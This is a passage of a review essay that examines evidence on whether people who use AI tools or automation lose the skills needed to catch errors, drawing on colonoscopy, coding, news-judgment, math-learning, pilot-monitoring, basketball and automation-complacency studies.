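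The MASAI trial in Sweden, the best-known radiology trial in the review, compared breast screening with and without AI support, but it doesn't show whether the same radiologists' unaided reading changed over time. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that finding more cancers didn't lead radiologists to miss others.

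### Finding what the AI leaves unmarked

A doctor supervising AI most needs her own detection skill when the AI misses a polyp. Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 adenomas and she removes all of those. If she finds 60% of the other ten by herself, she misses four. If her own search becomes a fifth less effective, which is about the relative fall in Poland, she finds 48% of them and misses about five.

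Without the software, the same decline would increase her misses from 40 to 52. Good software can therefore hide most of a doctor's loss of ability while it is working. With the software on, the decline adds only a few misses, but these are the errors she is there to catch.

Neither Budzyń and colleagues nor Pedersen and colleagues directly measured whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's errors. They counted the patients in whom doctors found something, but didn't establish which polyps the AI had failed to mark or how many of those the doctors found. They also didn't test whether doctors had become worse at dismissing false marks. The detection rate could even have fallen because doctors saw the same tiny polyps but applied a stricter standard for removing them.

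A doctor's performance without AI is also an imperfect measure of how carefully she searches with it. When she uses the software, she may search less carefully because she expects it to alert her, even if her unaided ability hasn't changed. The polyps that the software misses may also be unusually hard or easy for a person to see, so her overall detection rate without AI doesn't show how many of them she would catch.

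Sessile serrated lesions can also turn into cancer, but they look quite different from ordinary adenomas. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the benefits of AI for finding them are smaller or inconsistent, so doctors have to rely more on their own search. Budzyń and colleagues left these lesions out of the detection rate in their Polish study. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov were concerned that doctors who wait for the AI's marks may miss lesions it doesn't capture. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss could be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

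Researchers could test this directly by recording colonoscopies, all with the AI switched on, before and after doctors spend several months working with it. Experts would then review the recordings for visible polyps that the software hadn't marked, and count how many of these the doctor had found. A second colonoscopy straight after the first could reveal polyps that never came into view. Because unmarked polyps are uncommon, the study would need many patients. It would also need a group of doctors who don't normally use AI, to show how much detection changes for other reasons.

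## Experiments on people who used chatbots and coding assistants

The colonoscopy studies had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. Researchers studying chatbots and coding assistants can create a comparison group by randomly giving an AI tool to some participants and then testing everyone without it. But most of these experiments last an hour or less, and many teach people something new, so they are better at showing whether AI keeps people from learning a skill than whether it makes them lose one.

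### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two small tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. All had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio. The researchers randomly assigned 26 to work with a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request, and 26 to work without it. Both groups had written instructions and could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

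The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, which it supported. The difference was statistically significant and equal to 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic describes the AI group's score as "17% lower," meaning 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter lower in relative terms. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points, so the exact size is slightly uncertain. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be due to chance.

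The quiz covered the ideas behind Trio, code reading (saying what a piece of code does) and debugging (finding and explaining a fault). The last two are the closest to what a reviewer of AI-written code does. The gap between the groups was largest on debugging and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin show the scores by question type only in a chart, and they hadn't planned this comparison. With 26 people in each group, the order of the gaps could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

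A plausible reason for the gap in debugging, though, is that the AI users got less practice at fixing errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio starts and waits for operations, which the quiz also covered. Of the 12 people who finished both tasks without any errors, ten had AI. Bainbridge thought that automatic control likewise left plant operators with less practice at handling faults.

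Answering a debugging question still differs from supervising AI, because people answering one know to look for a fault. Someone reviewing AI-written code has to notice the fault without being prompted. Shen and Tamkin also didn't test whether people who had learned less about Trio would approve more faulty Trio code.

Anthropic's summary describes the participants as "mostly junior," but according to the paper, 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So general experience didn't seem to prevent AI users from learning less about the new library, although the groups are too small to compare experience levels closely.

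Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant. The table covers 24 of the 26 people in the AI group.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
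| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these scores don't show that it is harmless to people who use it to understand the code. A stronger programmer may be more likely to ask about concepts, and someone who keeps asking the AI to fix her code may already be struggling. Anthropic doesn't claim in its summary that the way people used the AI caused their scores.

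The assistant in this experiment only answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents leave people with even less to do. Their prediction is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

### Other results on code

A larger trial found that using AI had almost no effect on learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares experiments in this field, describes the trial, in which 275 people did a coding exercise with an AI tool called Iris, with ChatGPT or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the group without AI. On a supervised test without AI, their gains were only 0.07 and 0.01 standard deviations smaller than that group's.

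The estimated harm is smaller in the larger studies. Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations in a pilot study with 20 people and 0.74 in their main study, and the gap was close to zero in the trial with 275 people. The true effect on Trio learners may therefore be smaller than 0.74. But the trials also used different tasks and tests, and Shen and Tamkin changed their own tasks after the pilot by adding hints about ordinary Python.

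Some studies measure what programmers remember about their own code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compares 29 students who had AI with 26 who didn't. The AI users scored 89% on the coding task and the others 69%. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI users accurately recalled a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. This resembles the experiments on saved files, in which people remembered less of what a computer stored for them. Forgetting a line of code doesn't make someone a worse programmer, but someone who forgets how a program works has to figure it out again before checking a change to it.

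In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), participants read code that someone else had written and averaged 3.22 out of 4 on comprehension questions after having AI assistance and 3.23 without it. This gives no sign that asking AI about existing code harms comprehension, at least when the code is fairly easy to understand. Most scores were near the maximum, so the test could easily have missed a difference on harder code.

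### Detecting fake news after using a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, came closer to testing error detection. They recruited 105 adults online to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. After dropouts and failed attention checks, 67 remained.

Participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot searched the web and tried to persuade participants of the right answer when they were wrong. Participants' accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after discussing an item than before.

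In the last part of each session, participants judged new items alone, just after using the chatbot. Their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0, which is the source of the reported 15% decline. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started," but the week 0 accuracy was also measured just after participants had used the chatbot.

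The judgments people made at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, are a better test of whether they had become worse after a month. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may or may not have been a real loss. In week 2, they were slightly more accurate than in week 0.

Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall at the end of the sessions came partly from short-term dependence on the chatbot or from tiredness, and that people recovered between sessions. Lost skill wouldn't normally return after two weeks without practice. They still warn in the abstract that AI may damage people's long-term ability to detect misinformation, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

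The study also had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so it is hard to rule out that people simply became bored with the task by the third session. The fakes in week 4 may also have been harder to spot, because the researchers spread their 49 news items across the sessions.

Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 percentage points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more reluctant to call items fake, they would also have mislabeled fewer real items. This suggests that they became worse at telling fake items from real ones, unless their accuracy on real items was already too high to rise much.

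Before the experiment, Rani and colleagues removed the six news items that the chatbot had classified wrongly, so participants had no chance to catch it making a mistake. People who changed their minds when it disagreed with them were therefore right to do so. The experiment shows how well participants judged news after using a reliable chatbot, but not whether they would have noticed if it had become unreliable.

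Rani and colleagues also looked at what the chatbot did in each conversation. People tended to do better on fake items afterwards if it had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29). But guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before the conversation, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Rani and colleagues didn't assign participants to a questioning or a persuasive chatbot. They also compared more than 20 kinds of conversation, so a few correlations would probably look significant by chance.

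MIT News also reports that a fifth of the participants were "Dependency Developers," who gradually came to accept the chatbot's guidance passively. The researchers sorted people into this and four other types by reading their comments. The types aren't very distinct. The paper uses the same comments from one participant to illustrate both growing dependence and growing skepticism.

### Fractions and reading

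*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants worked on a series of problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the solution to each one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems as a test. Each experiment took about 15 minutes or less, including the test.

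| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analyzed (with AI, without) | 185, 120 | 308, 277 | 85, 83 |
| Problems practiced with AI available | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Solved in the test (with AI, without) | 57%, 74% | 71%, 77% | 76%, 89% |
| Skipped in the test (with AI, without) | 20%, 11% | 10%, 7% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the assistant could meet that requirement without knowing any arithmetic. This removed about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group, so more people who were weak at arithmetic remained in the AI group.

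The second experiment excluded some people based on a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. The second experiment is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect on fractions.

Ten minutes with an AI assistant can't have made adults forget fractions they had presumably learned years earlier. A likelier explanation is that the people without AI refreshed their skills by solving the practice problems, while many of the others copied answers. Another is that people who had just been getting instant answers tried less hard. In all three experiments, the extra skipping is about half as large as the gap in solved problems, so it could explain up to half of the gap if people would have solved the problems they skipped.

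Participants had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. They could give up on a fraction problem in an online survey without consequences, whereas a professional who gives up on checking a contract may get into trouble. The results are therefore better evidence about willingness to make an effort than about lost skill, and the effect could be smaller at work.

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI, and skipped slightly fewer problems. These results are the basis for the claim that asking for hints does no harm.

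But participants chose how to use the assistant and reported it themselves. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used it, solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI. Neither group had relied on AI, so its use can't explain the difference. The people who ignored the assistant were probably better at fractions or more determined, and the same could be true of those who asked for hints. All the groups had scored about the same on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

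### Mathematics lessons in Turkey

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. The students practiced mathematics in three groups, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which teachers had helped prepare and which gave hints instead of answers. The third used ordinary resources such as textbooks. The sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades, and students then took an exam without any help.

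During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who never had AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 60 marks, a score 17% lower would be about 50.

The GPT Tutor group did about as well in the exam as the students without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*. Bastani and colleagues say more cautiously that the tutor "largely mitigated" the harm. Students more than doubled their practice scores with the tutor but apparently learned no more than students with textbooks. Teachers who saw only the practice scores would have misjudged how either chatbot affected learning.

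This experiment gives the best evidence that the way people use AI matters, because the researchers decided which students got answers and which got hints. In the studies by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues, the researchers could only observe how people chose to use AI. But the comparison between answers and hints doesn't isolate the effect of hints, because GPT Tutor also included material from teachers. The researchers also assigned whole groups, such as classes, rather than individual students. Students in a class share a teacher, so the results are less precise than if the same number of students had been assigned individually.

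Other experiments fit the idea that doing good work with AI doesn't teach people to do it alone. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background could do data-science tasks with AI, but lost that advantage once they no longer had AI. They had never been able to do these tasks alone, so they hadn't lost a skill. But an employer who saw how well they did with AI might still put them in charge of checking such work.

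### From learners to experts

These experiments give fairly good evidence that people can learn less when AI gives them answers, though the GPT Tutor result and the 275-person coding trial suggest that this doesn't always happen. A reviewer who learned her job by getting answers from AI might lack knowledge she needs to recognize errors, but none of the experiments followed learners into a job to test this.

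None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how years of using AI affect an expert. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and acknowledge that the effect might build up or wear off with daily use. Repeating a 15-minute experiment with more people wouldn't show which of these happens.

Experts still have to learn, especially in programming, where new tools keep replacing old ones. Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were experienced programmers who didn't know Trio. A programmer like them could stay fluent in everything she learned before AI but understand less and less of what came later. Good results on a test of her old skills would then be falsely reassuring, because much of the code she has to review uses the newer tools.

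Surveys can reach people who have used AI at work for a long time, but they are poor evidence about its effects. In *AI tools in society*, Michael Gerlich (2025) found that people who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. Shen and Tamkin, as well as Liu and colleagues, point out that such a correlation doesn't establish a cause. Disliking working through problems may lead people to use AI more. Knowledge workers surveyed by Lee and colleagues (2025) reported making less mental effort when using generative AI, but this doesn't show that they became worse at their tasks.

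Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays with an AI assistant, and described the result as "cognitive debt." Liu and colleagues list this among studies limited by small samples. Even in a large study, lower brain activity during AI-assisted writing wouldn't show that people write or judge essays less well when they later work alone.

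## Whether finding errors takes the same skill as doing the task

Losing a skill makes people worse supervisors only if they need that skill to notice errors, and most of the experiments on AI users didn't test whether they do. Engineering psychologists took up the question in the 1970s, when autopilots were doing more of the flying, by asking whether pilots notice a malfunction sooner while flying by hand or while watching the autopilot.

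### Steering a cursor or watching an autopilot steer it

*The Internal Model*, a 1979 report by Kessel and Wickens, describes an experiment with 18 male university students (16 according to its abstract). On a small screen, a cursor followed a target that moved along a partly predictable path. Some students steered the cursor with a joystick while random disturbances pushed it around. Others watched a simulated autopilot steer it.

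Occasionally, the computer changed how the cursor responded to the joystick. Normally the joystick controlled a mixture of the cursor's speed and acceleration. After the change it controlled almost only acceleration, so the cursor behaved more like a puck on ice, which keeps sliding until someone pushes it the other way. The computer made the change only when the cursor was close to the target, because otherwise a sudden jump could have revealed the change.

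Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If they didn't notice it within six seconds, the cursor gradually returned to normal. Each trial lasted two and a half minutes and contained four to six changes. Students could earn more by detecting the changes well.

The experiment had two sessions of three days each. Each session began with a day of training, in which students practiced with the cursor in both its normal and changed states. The three groups differed in what they did in each session.

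| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Steered first | Steered | Monitored |
| Monitored first | Monitored | Steered |
| Monitored throughout | Monitored | Monitored |

Kessel and Wickens combined speed and accuracy into one score. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination, multiplied it by ten, and subtracted the average detection time in seconds. Someone who guessed and took five seconds would score 0, and someone who detected every change instantly would score 10.

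In the first session, the students who steered detected changes faster and more accurately than those who monitored (F(1,10) = 18.4, p < .001). F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and with groups this small it has to exceed about 4.96 to be statistically significant.

This result alone is weak evidence about skill, because someone who is steering also has more information. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, listed the likely advantages of steering before running an earlier version of the experiment with five people. A person who steers can feel her own hand making unusual movements. She can also compare what she did to the joystick with what the cursor did. Kessel and Wickens later added that she can nudge the joystick to test a suspicion. She loses all of these advantages when she lets go of the joystick.

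### What the students kept after they stopped steering

The second session is therefore more important. When the students who had steered first switched to monitoring, they had the same information as any other monitor, but they still detected changes better than students who monitored without having steered (F(1,10) = 5.19, p < .05). The published version, *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982), adds that monitors who had steered before relied on different perceptual cues from those who hadn't.

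Kessel and Wickens explain this with an internal model, meaning a person's sense of how a system should respond to a given input. Someone who steers sees the result of each of her actions, while someone who only watches can't easily tell whether the autopilot or a random disturbance moved the cursor. The watcher's expectations stay vaguer, so a response has to be more unusual before she notices it. Bainbridge similarly thought that people learn how a process works by acting on it.

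Experience with monitoring helped students much less when they later steered. On their first day of testing, students who had monitored before were better at detecting changes while steering than students who hadn't, but the difference had disappeared by the second day and wasn't statistically significant overall.

The students who monitored throughout did no better in the second session than in the first, although they heard after every trial how well they had done. This counts against the view that checking is a separate skill, since practice at checking should then make people better at it. But the extra practice lasted only three days, and the students may already have learned all they could from watching this display.

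The evidence that steering improved later monitoring is not strong. An F of 5.19 barely reaches significance, and each group had only six students. The students who had steered had also spent three days with the equipment, while the comparison group was new to it. Kessel and Wickens considered this objection and replied that the group that monitored throughout had gained nothing from its extra days. That is reasonable, but comparing the two groups' second sessions directly would have been more convincing.

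### When pilots noticed more by watching

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that pilots detected a failure significantly faster when it affected something the autopilot was controlling than when it affected something they were controlling themselves. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated airliner with no view of the runway. On some approaches they flew entirely by hand, on others they only monitored the autopilot, and on the rest they controlled either the plane's sideways path or its descent while the autopilot controlled the other.

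*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, reports that pilots caught every failure in the part of the flying they had left to the autopilot but missed some in the part they were doing by hand.

Pilots had the least work when they were only monitoring, which may explain part of the difference. (Gawron reports the opposite result for workload, but this conflicts with Ephrath and Curry's own summary.) Ephrath and Curry still concluded that whether a pilot was flying or monitoring mattered apart from his workload.

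The two experiments used different kinds of failure. In the cursor experiment, the system began to respond differently to the same joystick movement, which a person steering has a good chance of noticing. In the landing experiment, the plane handled normally but drifted off its path. Pilots flying by hand were following a flight director that guided them the wrong way. They could follow it perfectly without feeling anything unusual, and doing so took attention away from the instruments that would have revealed the problem.

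William Rouse proposed in 1981 that both results could be right. As Gawron quotes him, controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them cues that directly reveal the failure and they have enough attention left to use them. Otherwise, controlling the system only adds to their work. Five years earlier, Thomas Sheridan had similarly recommended that people monitor rather than steer when steering would leave them little time for other important displays.

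Several results fit Rouse's proposal. Kessel and Wickens sometimes gave students a second task, keeping an unstable cursor centered with the other hand. This harmed detection more among students who were steering than among those who were monitoring, but the steering students still did better. Making the second task harder changed little. In a later experiment by the same researchers, which Gawron describes, mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting failures, while a second steering task did more harm to people who were already steering. So the kind of work competing for a person's attention seems to matter, as well as the amount.

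In the experiment by van den Eijkel and colleagues, pilots noticed an engine failure equally fast with the autopilot on and when flying by hand, but from different cues. With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 first saw a drop on an engine gauge. When they flew by hand, only seven noticed the gauge first, and the other 13 noticed the plane rolling and turning. Flying by hand gave them one useful cue and apparently made them less likely to use another. Pilots may have noticed ice, which didn't show on any gauge, slightly sooner when flying by hand.

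Steering can even hide a fault, because someone who quickly adapts to a change removes the visible error that would have revealed it, as Wickens and Kessel pointed out in 1977. This seems to have happened to the two pilots who unknowingly corrected for ice until the plane began to stall.

It is less clear which cues help people who are steering. Wickens and Kessel thought the main one was the feel of the joystick. Gawron describes a follow-up in which they compared a joystick with some resistance to one with none. They expected people to detect fewer failures without the resistance, but this didn't happen.

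Ephrath and Curry compared how well 15 pilots detected failures while flying and while watching. All of the pilots knew how to fly, so the experiment can't show how well an unskilled person would have detected the failures. It therefore doesn't show that supervisors don't need to practice the task, although people sometimes take it as evidence of that. A pilot might notice more while watching than while flying, and still notice much more than someone who had never learned to fly. Rouse's rule has the same limit. It can help a designer decide who should be steering at a given moment, but not how much steering practice a monitor needs beforehand.

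In their second session, Kessel and Wickens compared monitors who differed in skill, and those who had done the task did better.

An experiment on ships' control systems, also described by Gawron, suggests that doing part of the task may help too. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing disturbances. With one aid, students entered values from the affected equipment, while the other made the diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students took more incorrect actions with the automatic one. After the aids were removed, the students who had entered values approached problems in a more structured way. However, the experiment tested fault diagnosis, and all the students already knew that something might be wrong.

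### Basketball players and people who watch them

Sport allows a different comparison, because some people have watched a game for years without playing it at a high level. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared how well three groups could predict from films whether a free throw would go in: professional players, novices, and coaches and sports journalists, who had seen about as much basketball as the players.

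The players predicted the outcome earlier and more accurately than the other two groups. *Brainy Empathy on the Basketball Court*, a journalist's account of the research, reports that players were right about two-thirds of the time, coaches and journalists 44% of the time, and novices 40%. Participants could also answer that they didn't know, which is probably why two of these figures are below half. If the figures are right, years of watching had improved the coaches' and journalists' predictions very little.

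The players' predictions were already more accurate before the ball left the shooter's hands, so Aglioti and colleagues concluded that they were judging from the shooter's body movements. The researchers also used magnetic pulses to measure how strongly each person's motor system responded to the films. According to *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, a review of research on predicting actions, the motor systems of both players and expert watchers responded more strongly while they watched free throws. But only the players' motor systems responded more to misses than to successful shots. This suggests that practice at shooting had made the players sensitive to errors in other people's shots.

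Players had a smaller advantage in a larger study, *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* (Li and Feng, 2020), which tested 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 non-athletes. Both groups of players did better than the non-athletes only when they could watch the ball falling toward the basket. They had no advantage when the film stopped earlier, though they should have had one if they were reading the shooter's body. Professionals may have an ability that college players lack, but it would then be rarer than the original experiment suggests.

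Players were also better mainly at predicting shots that went in. This matters for supervision because a missed shot corresponds to the error someone is supposed to catch. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes research in which skilled players tended to predict success and were less accurate than novices about their own misses. Someone who tends to answer "in" will do well on successful shots and badly on misses, even if she sees nothing that a novice doesn't. In signal detection terms, the players have a different response criterion from novices, but their sensitivity may be no higher.

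An experienced programmer reviewing AI-written code could have a similar bias, and may assume the code works if it looks like something she would have written. The basketball studies don't test this, but they are a reason to look at false alarms and misses separately when comparing experts with novices, since expertise could make errors easier to recognize and also make the expert readier to believe there aren't any.

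Predicting a shot's outcome also relies unusually heavily on physical experience. A player knows how a bad release feels, while a lawyer reading a contract has no comparable physical sense to draw on. The finding that players predict shots better than people who only watch may therefore apply more to pilots and surgeons than to people who review text.

### Reading code, writing code and finding faults

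Programming is closer to the work that many people now supervise. Lopez and colleagues (2008) analyzed an exam that students took after one semester of programming. Students had to trace code (work out step by step what it does with particular values), explain in plain English what a piece of code was for, and write code themselves. Those who were better at tracing or explaining code also tended to be better at writing it.

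A reviewer has to read code and work out what it does, so this link gives some reason to think that people who write code well will also review it well. But the correlation doesn't show that practice at writing code makes people better at reading it. A student who attended every lecture, or who is good at logical problems, will probably do well on all three kinds of question.

Lopez and colleagues suggested that the skills might form a hierarchy, with basic knowledge of the language at the bottom, tracing and explaining code in the middle, and writing it at the top. If so, people might be able to read code they couldn't write. This would support the view that finding errors is a separate skill, since a programmer could lose some of her ability to write code and still understand what the AI had written. However, the students were beginners, and someone who has forgotten how to write code may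 not be in the same position as someone who hasn't yet learned.

None of these questions required students to notice a fault that nobody had mentioned. To do that, a reviewer has to not only read the code correctly but also know what it was supposed to do and suspect that it might not do it. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions didn't require that suspicion either.

LaCour, Cantú and Davis came closer to testing this by giving students a faulty calculator. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to suspect it, but they may have been more suspicious of all answers, including correct ones. To show that numerical skill helps people tell wrong answers from right ones, a researcher would also have to count how often the same students doubted correct answers.

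The same design would work for AI output. Researchers could test how well each person does a task alone, then mix planted errors with correct output from an AI system and calculate each person's d′ to see whether skilled people detect more. To show that skill is the reason, they would also have to randomly assign people to spend the same number of hours practicing either the task or checking finished work, then compare how many errors each group found. Kessel and Wickens's experiment is still valuable because it did something like this, though its task was far simpler than reading a report or a program.

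### From building a skill to keeping it

Even if doing a task builds the ability to find errors in it, people won't necessarily lose that ability when they stop doing the task. Children often learn to read by sounding out words letter by letter. Adults who stopped doing this decades ago read better than they did as children, because reading itself keeps them in practice.

People may need to do a task to learn to monitor it, but not to stay good at monitoring it. Students in the cursor experiment seemed to need to steer to form a precise internal model, but watching the cursor might have been enough to maintain it. There is a slight hint of this in the results, because the students who had steered first improved from the first day of testing to the second after they switched to monitoring. But a few days without steering can't show what would happen after several years.

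It is also plausible that a monitor's mental model fades. She rarely finds out that her expectations have become vague, because the system seldom does anything surprising. If monitors need the kind of position-tracking the 747 pilots struggled with, they would gradually get worse at noticing when the system goes wrong.

If people need to do the task only to learn it, employers should have new staff work without the AI for some time, but staff could stop doing so once they are experienced. If the ability also fades, experienced staff would have to keep practicing. In the first case, Bainbridge's worry about later generations would also be more serious than the worry about current ones, because people who start with the automation in place would never form the internal model.

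Testing retired players would help show whether people can still predict free throws after they stop playing. If they did as well as current players, the ability would seem to last, but if they did no better than journalists, it would seem to depend on continued practice. Age and eyesight would complicate the comparison, but it would still be better evidence about disuse than a comparison between players and people who never played.

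A direct test would be to train all participants to steer and then divide them into three groups for six months. One group would only monitor, another would monitor and sometimes steer, and the third would do neither. If the group that only monitored became clumsy at steering but still noticed changes as well as the group that sometimes steered, disuse would have damaged steering skill but not error detection. Comparing them with the group that did neither would show whether monitoring had helped preserve error detection.

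### Errors a checker can see and errors she has to work out

Much of the disagreement about whether supervisors need task skill may come from people thinking of different kinds of errors. Anyone who looks can spot some errors, but a checker has to do part of the task herself to find others.

| Example | How a checker can find the error | Likely effect of losing task skill |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice is dated February 30 | She reads it | Almost none |
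| A program gives the wrong result for a case with a known answer | She runs a test | Small, if someone else has chosen good tests |
| A plane starts to descend too early | She compares what happens with what she expected | More misses, or slower detection |
| A total in a financial report is plausible but wrong | She calculates it again | More misses or more false alarms, depending on the kind of answer |

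The claim that checking is easier than producing is most convincing for errors like the first two. Kessel and Wickens studied the third kind. A single picture of the screen could not have shown that the cursor was responding wrongly, so people had to know how it should have moved to notice the error.

The kind of error can greatly affect how well people catch it. Gawron describes a 1968 experiment in which Vreuls and colleagues had pilots watch for autopilot failures during landing approaches. When the autopilot slowly steered the plane off course, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures. When it stopped controlling the plane, they missed 39 of 216. Without a warning light, they also took longer on average to notice that it had stopped (15.7 seconds, compared with 7.2).

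A likely reason is that a plane can stay on course for a while after its autopilot fails. The pilot sees nothing odd until the plane needs a correction that doesn't come, and even then has to know that a correction was due. Pilots missed fewer failures when they had a warning light, which let them see the error instead of having to infer it.

In some jobs, checking the AI's work is nearly the same as doing the task, as when a doctor searches for polyps that the AI has left unmarked. In these jobs, people who lose skill at the task would usually get worse at checking too.

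A checker who has to redo the work can also miss an error by making the same mistake as the AI. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong, and a reviewer works out every answer herself. If she is right 95% of the time, she would miss about one of the 20 errors, but she would miss about four if her skill fell until she was right 80% of the time.

On questions with many possible answers, such as calculations, she would still disagree with nearly all of the AI's wrong answers, because she would seldom make the same mistake. Losing skill would mostly lead her to raise more false alarms. When she is right 95% of the time, she disagrees with about 49 of the AI's 980 correct answers and nearly all of its 20 wrong ones, so the AI is at fault in about 29% of their disagreements. When she is right 80% of the time, she disagrees with about 196 correct answers, and the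 AI is at fault in only about 9% of their disagreements.

She would then have to investigate more than 200 disagreements to find 20 errors, and in most cases the mistake would be hers. After enough of these, she might reasonably start accepting the AI's answer whenever it differs from hers, and she would then catch none of its errors by redoing the work.

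## Whether supervisors miss errors through lost skill or lack of attention

A supervisor who knows a task well enough to recognize an error can still miss it because she wasn't paying attention. Experiments that last an hour or two can show how much inattention matters, because nobody loses a skill that quickly.

### Missed malfunctions in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple PC flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some people, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with a constant system were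 catching far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with a changing one.

Gawron gives detection rates from a similar experiment, which Parasuraman and three colleagues described in a 1996 book chapter. People who checked the engine by hand, while also steering and managing fuel, detected 70% of its malfunctions. When automation did the checking and people only monitored it, they detected less than 40%. Pilots monitoring the automation detected more, but still less than 60%. Gawron doesn't report how many malfunctions pilots detected by hand, so it isn't clear how much the automation lowered their detection rate.

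Loss of skill can't explain a drop that appears after 20 minutes. At the average rate of decline that Tatel and Ackerman found, 20 minutes without practice would lower accuracy by about 0.00004 standard deviations. Both groups in the 1993 study also spent the same amount of time with the automation, so they missed the same amount of practice.

People who had nothing to do except monitor the system detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed, so the failures weren't hard to recognize. Boredom is also an unlikely cause, since their task was presumably duller than monitoring the system while flying. People had trouble detecting failures when steering and managing fuel competed for their attention, as other work does in most supervisory jobs.

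Constant reliability probably makes people miss more errors because they settle into a routine. They soon decide how often to check the system, and nothing prompts them to check more often. If the system gets worse every 20 minutes, the repeated batches of failures give them a reason to keep checking. Most employers would prefer the constant system, and developers work hard to provide one.

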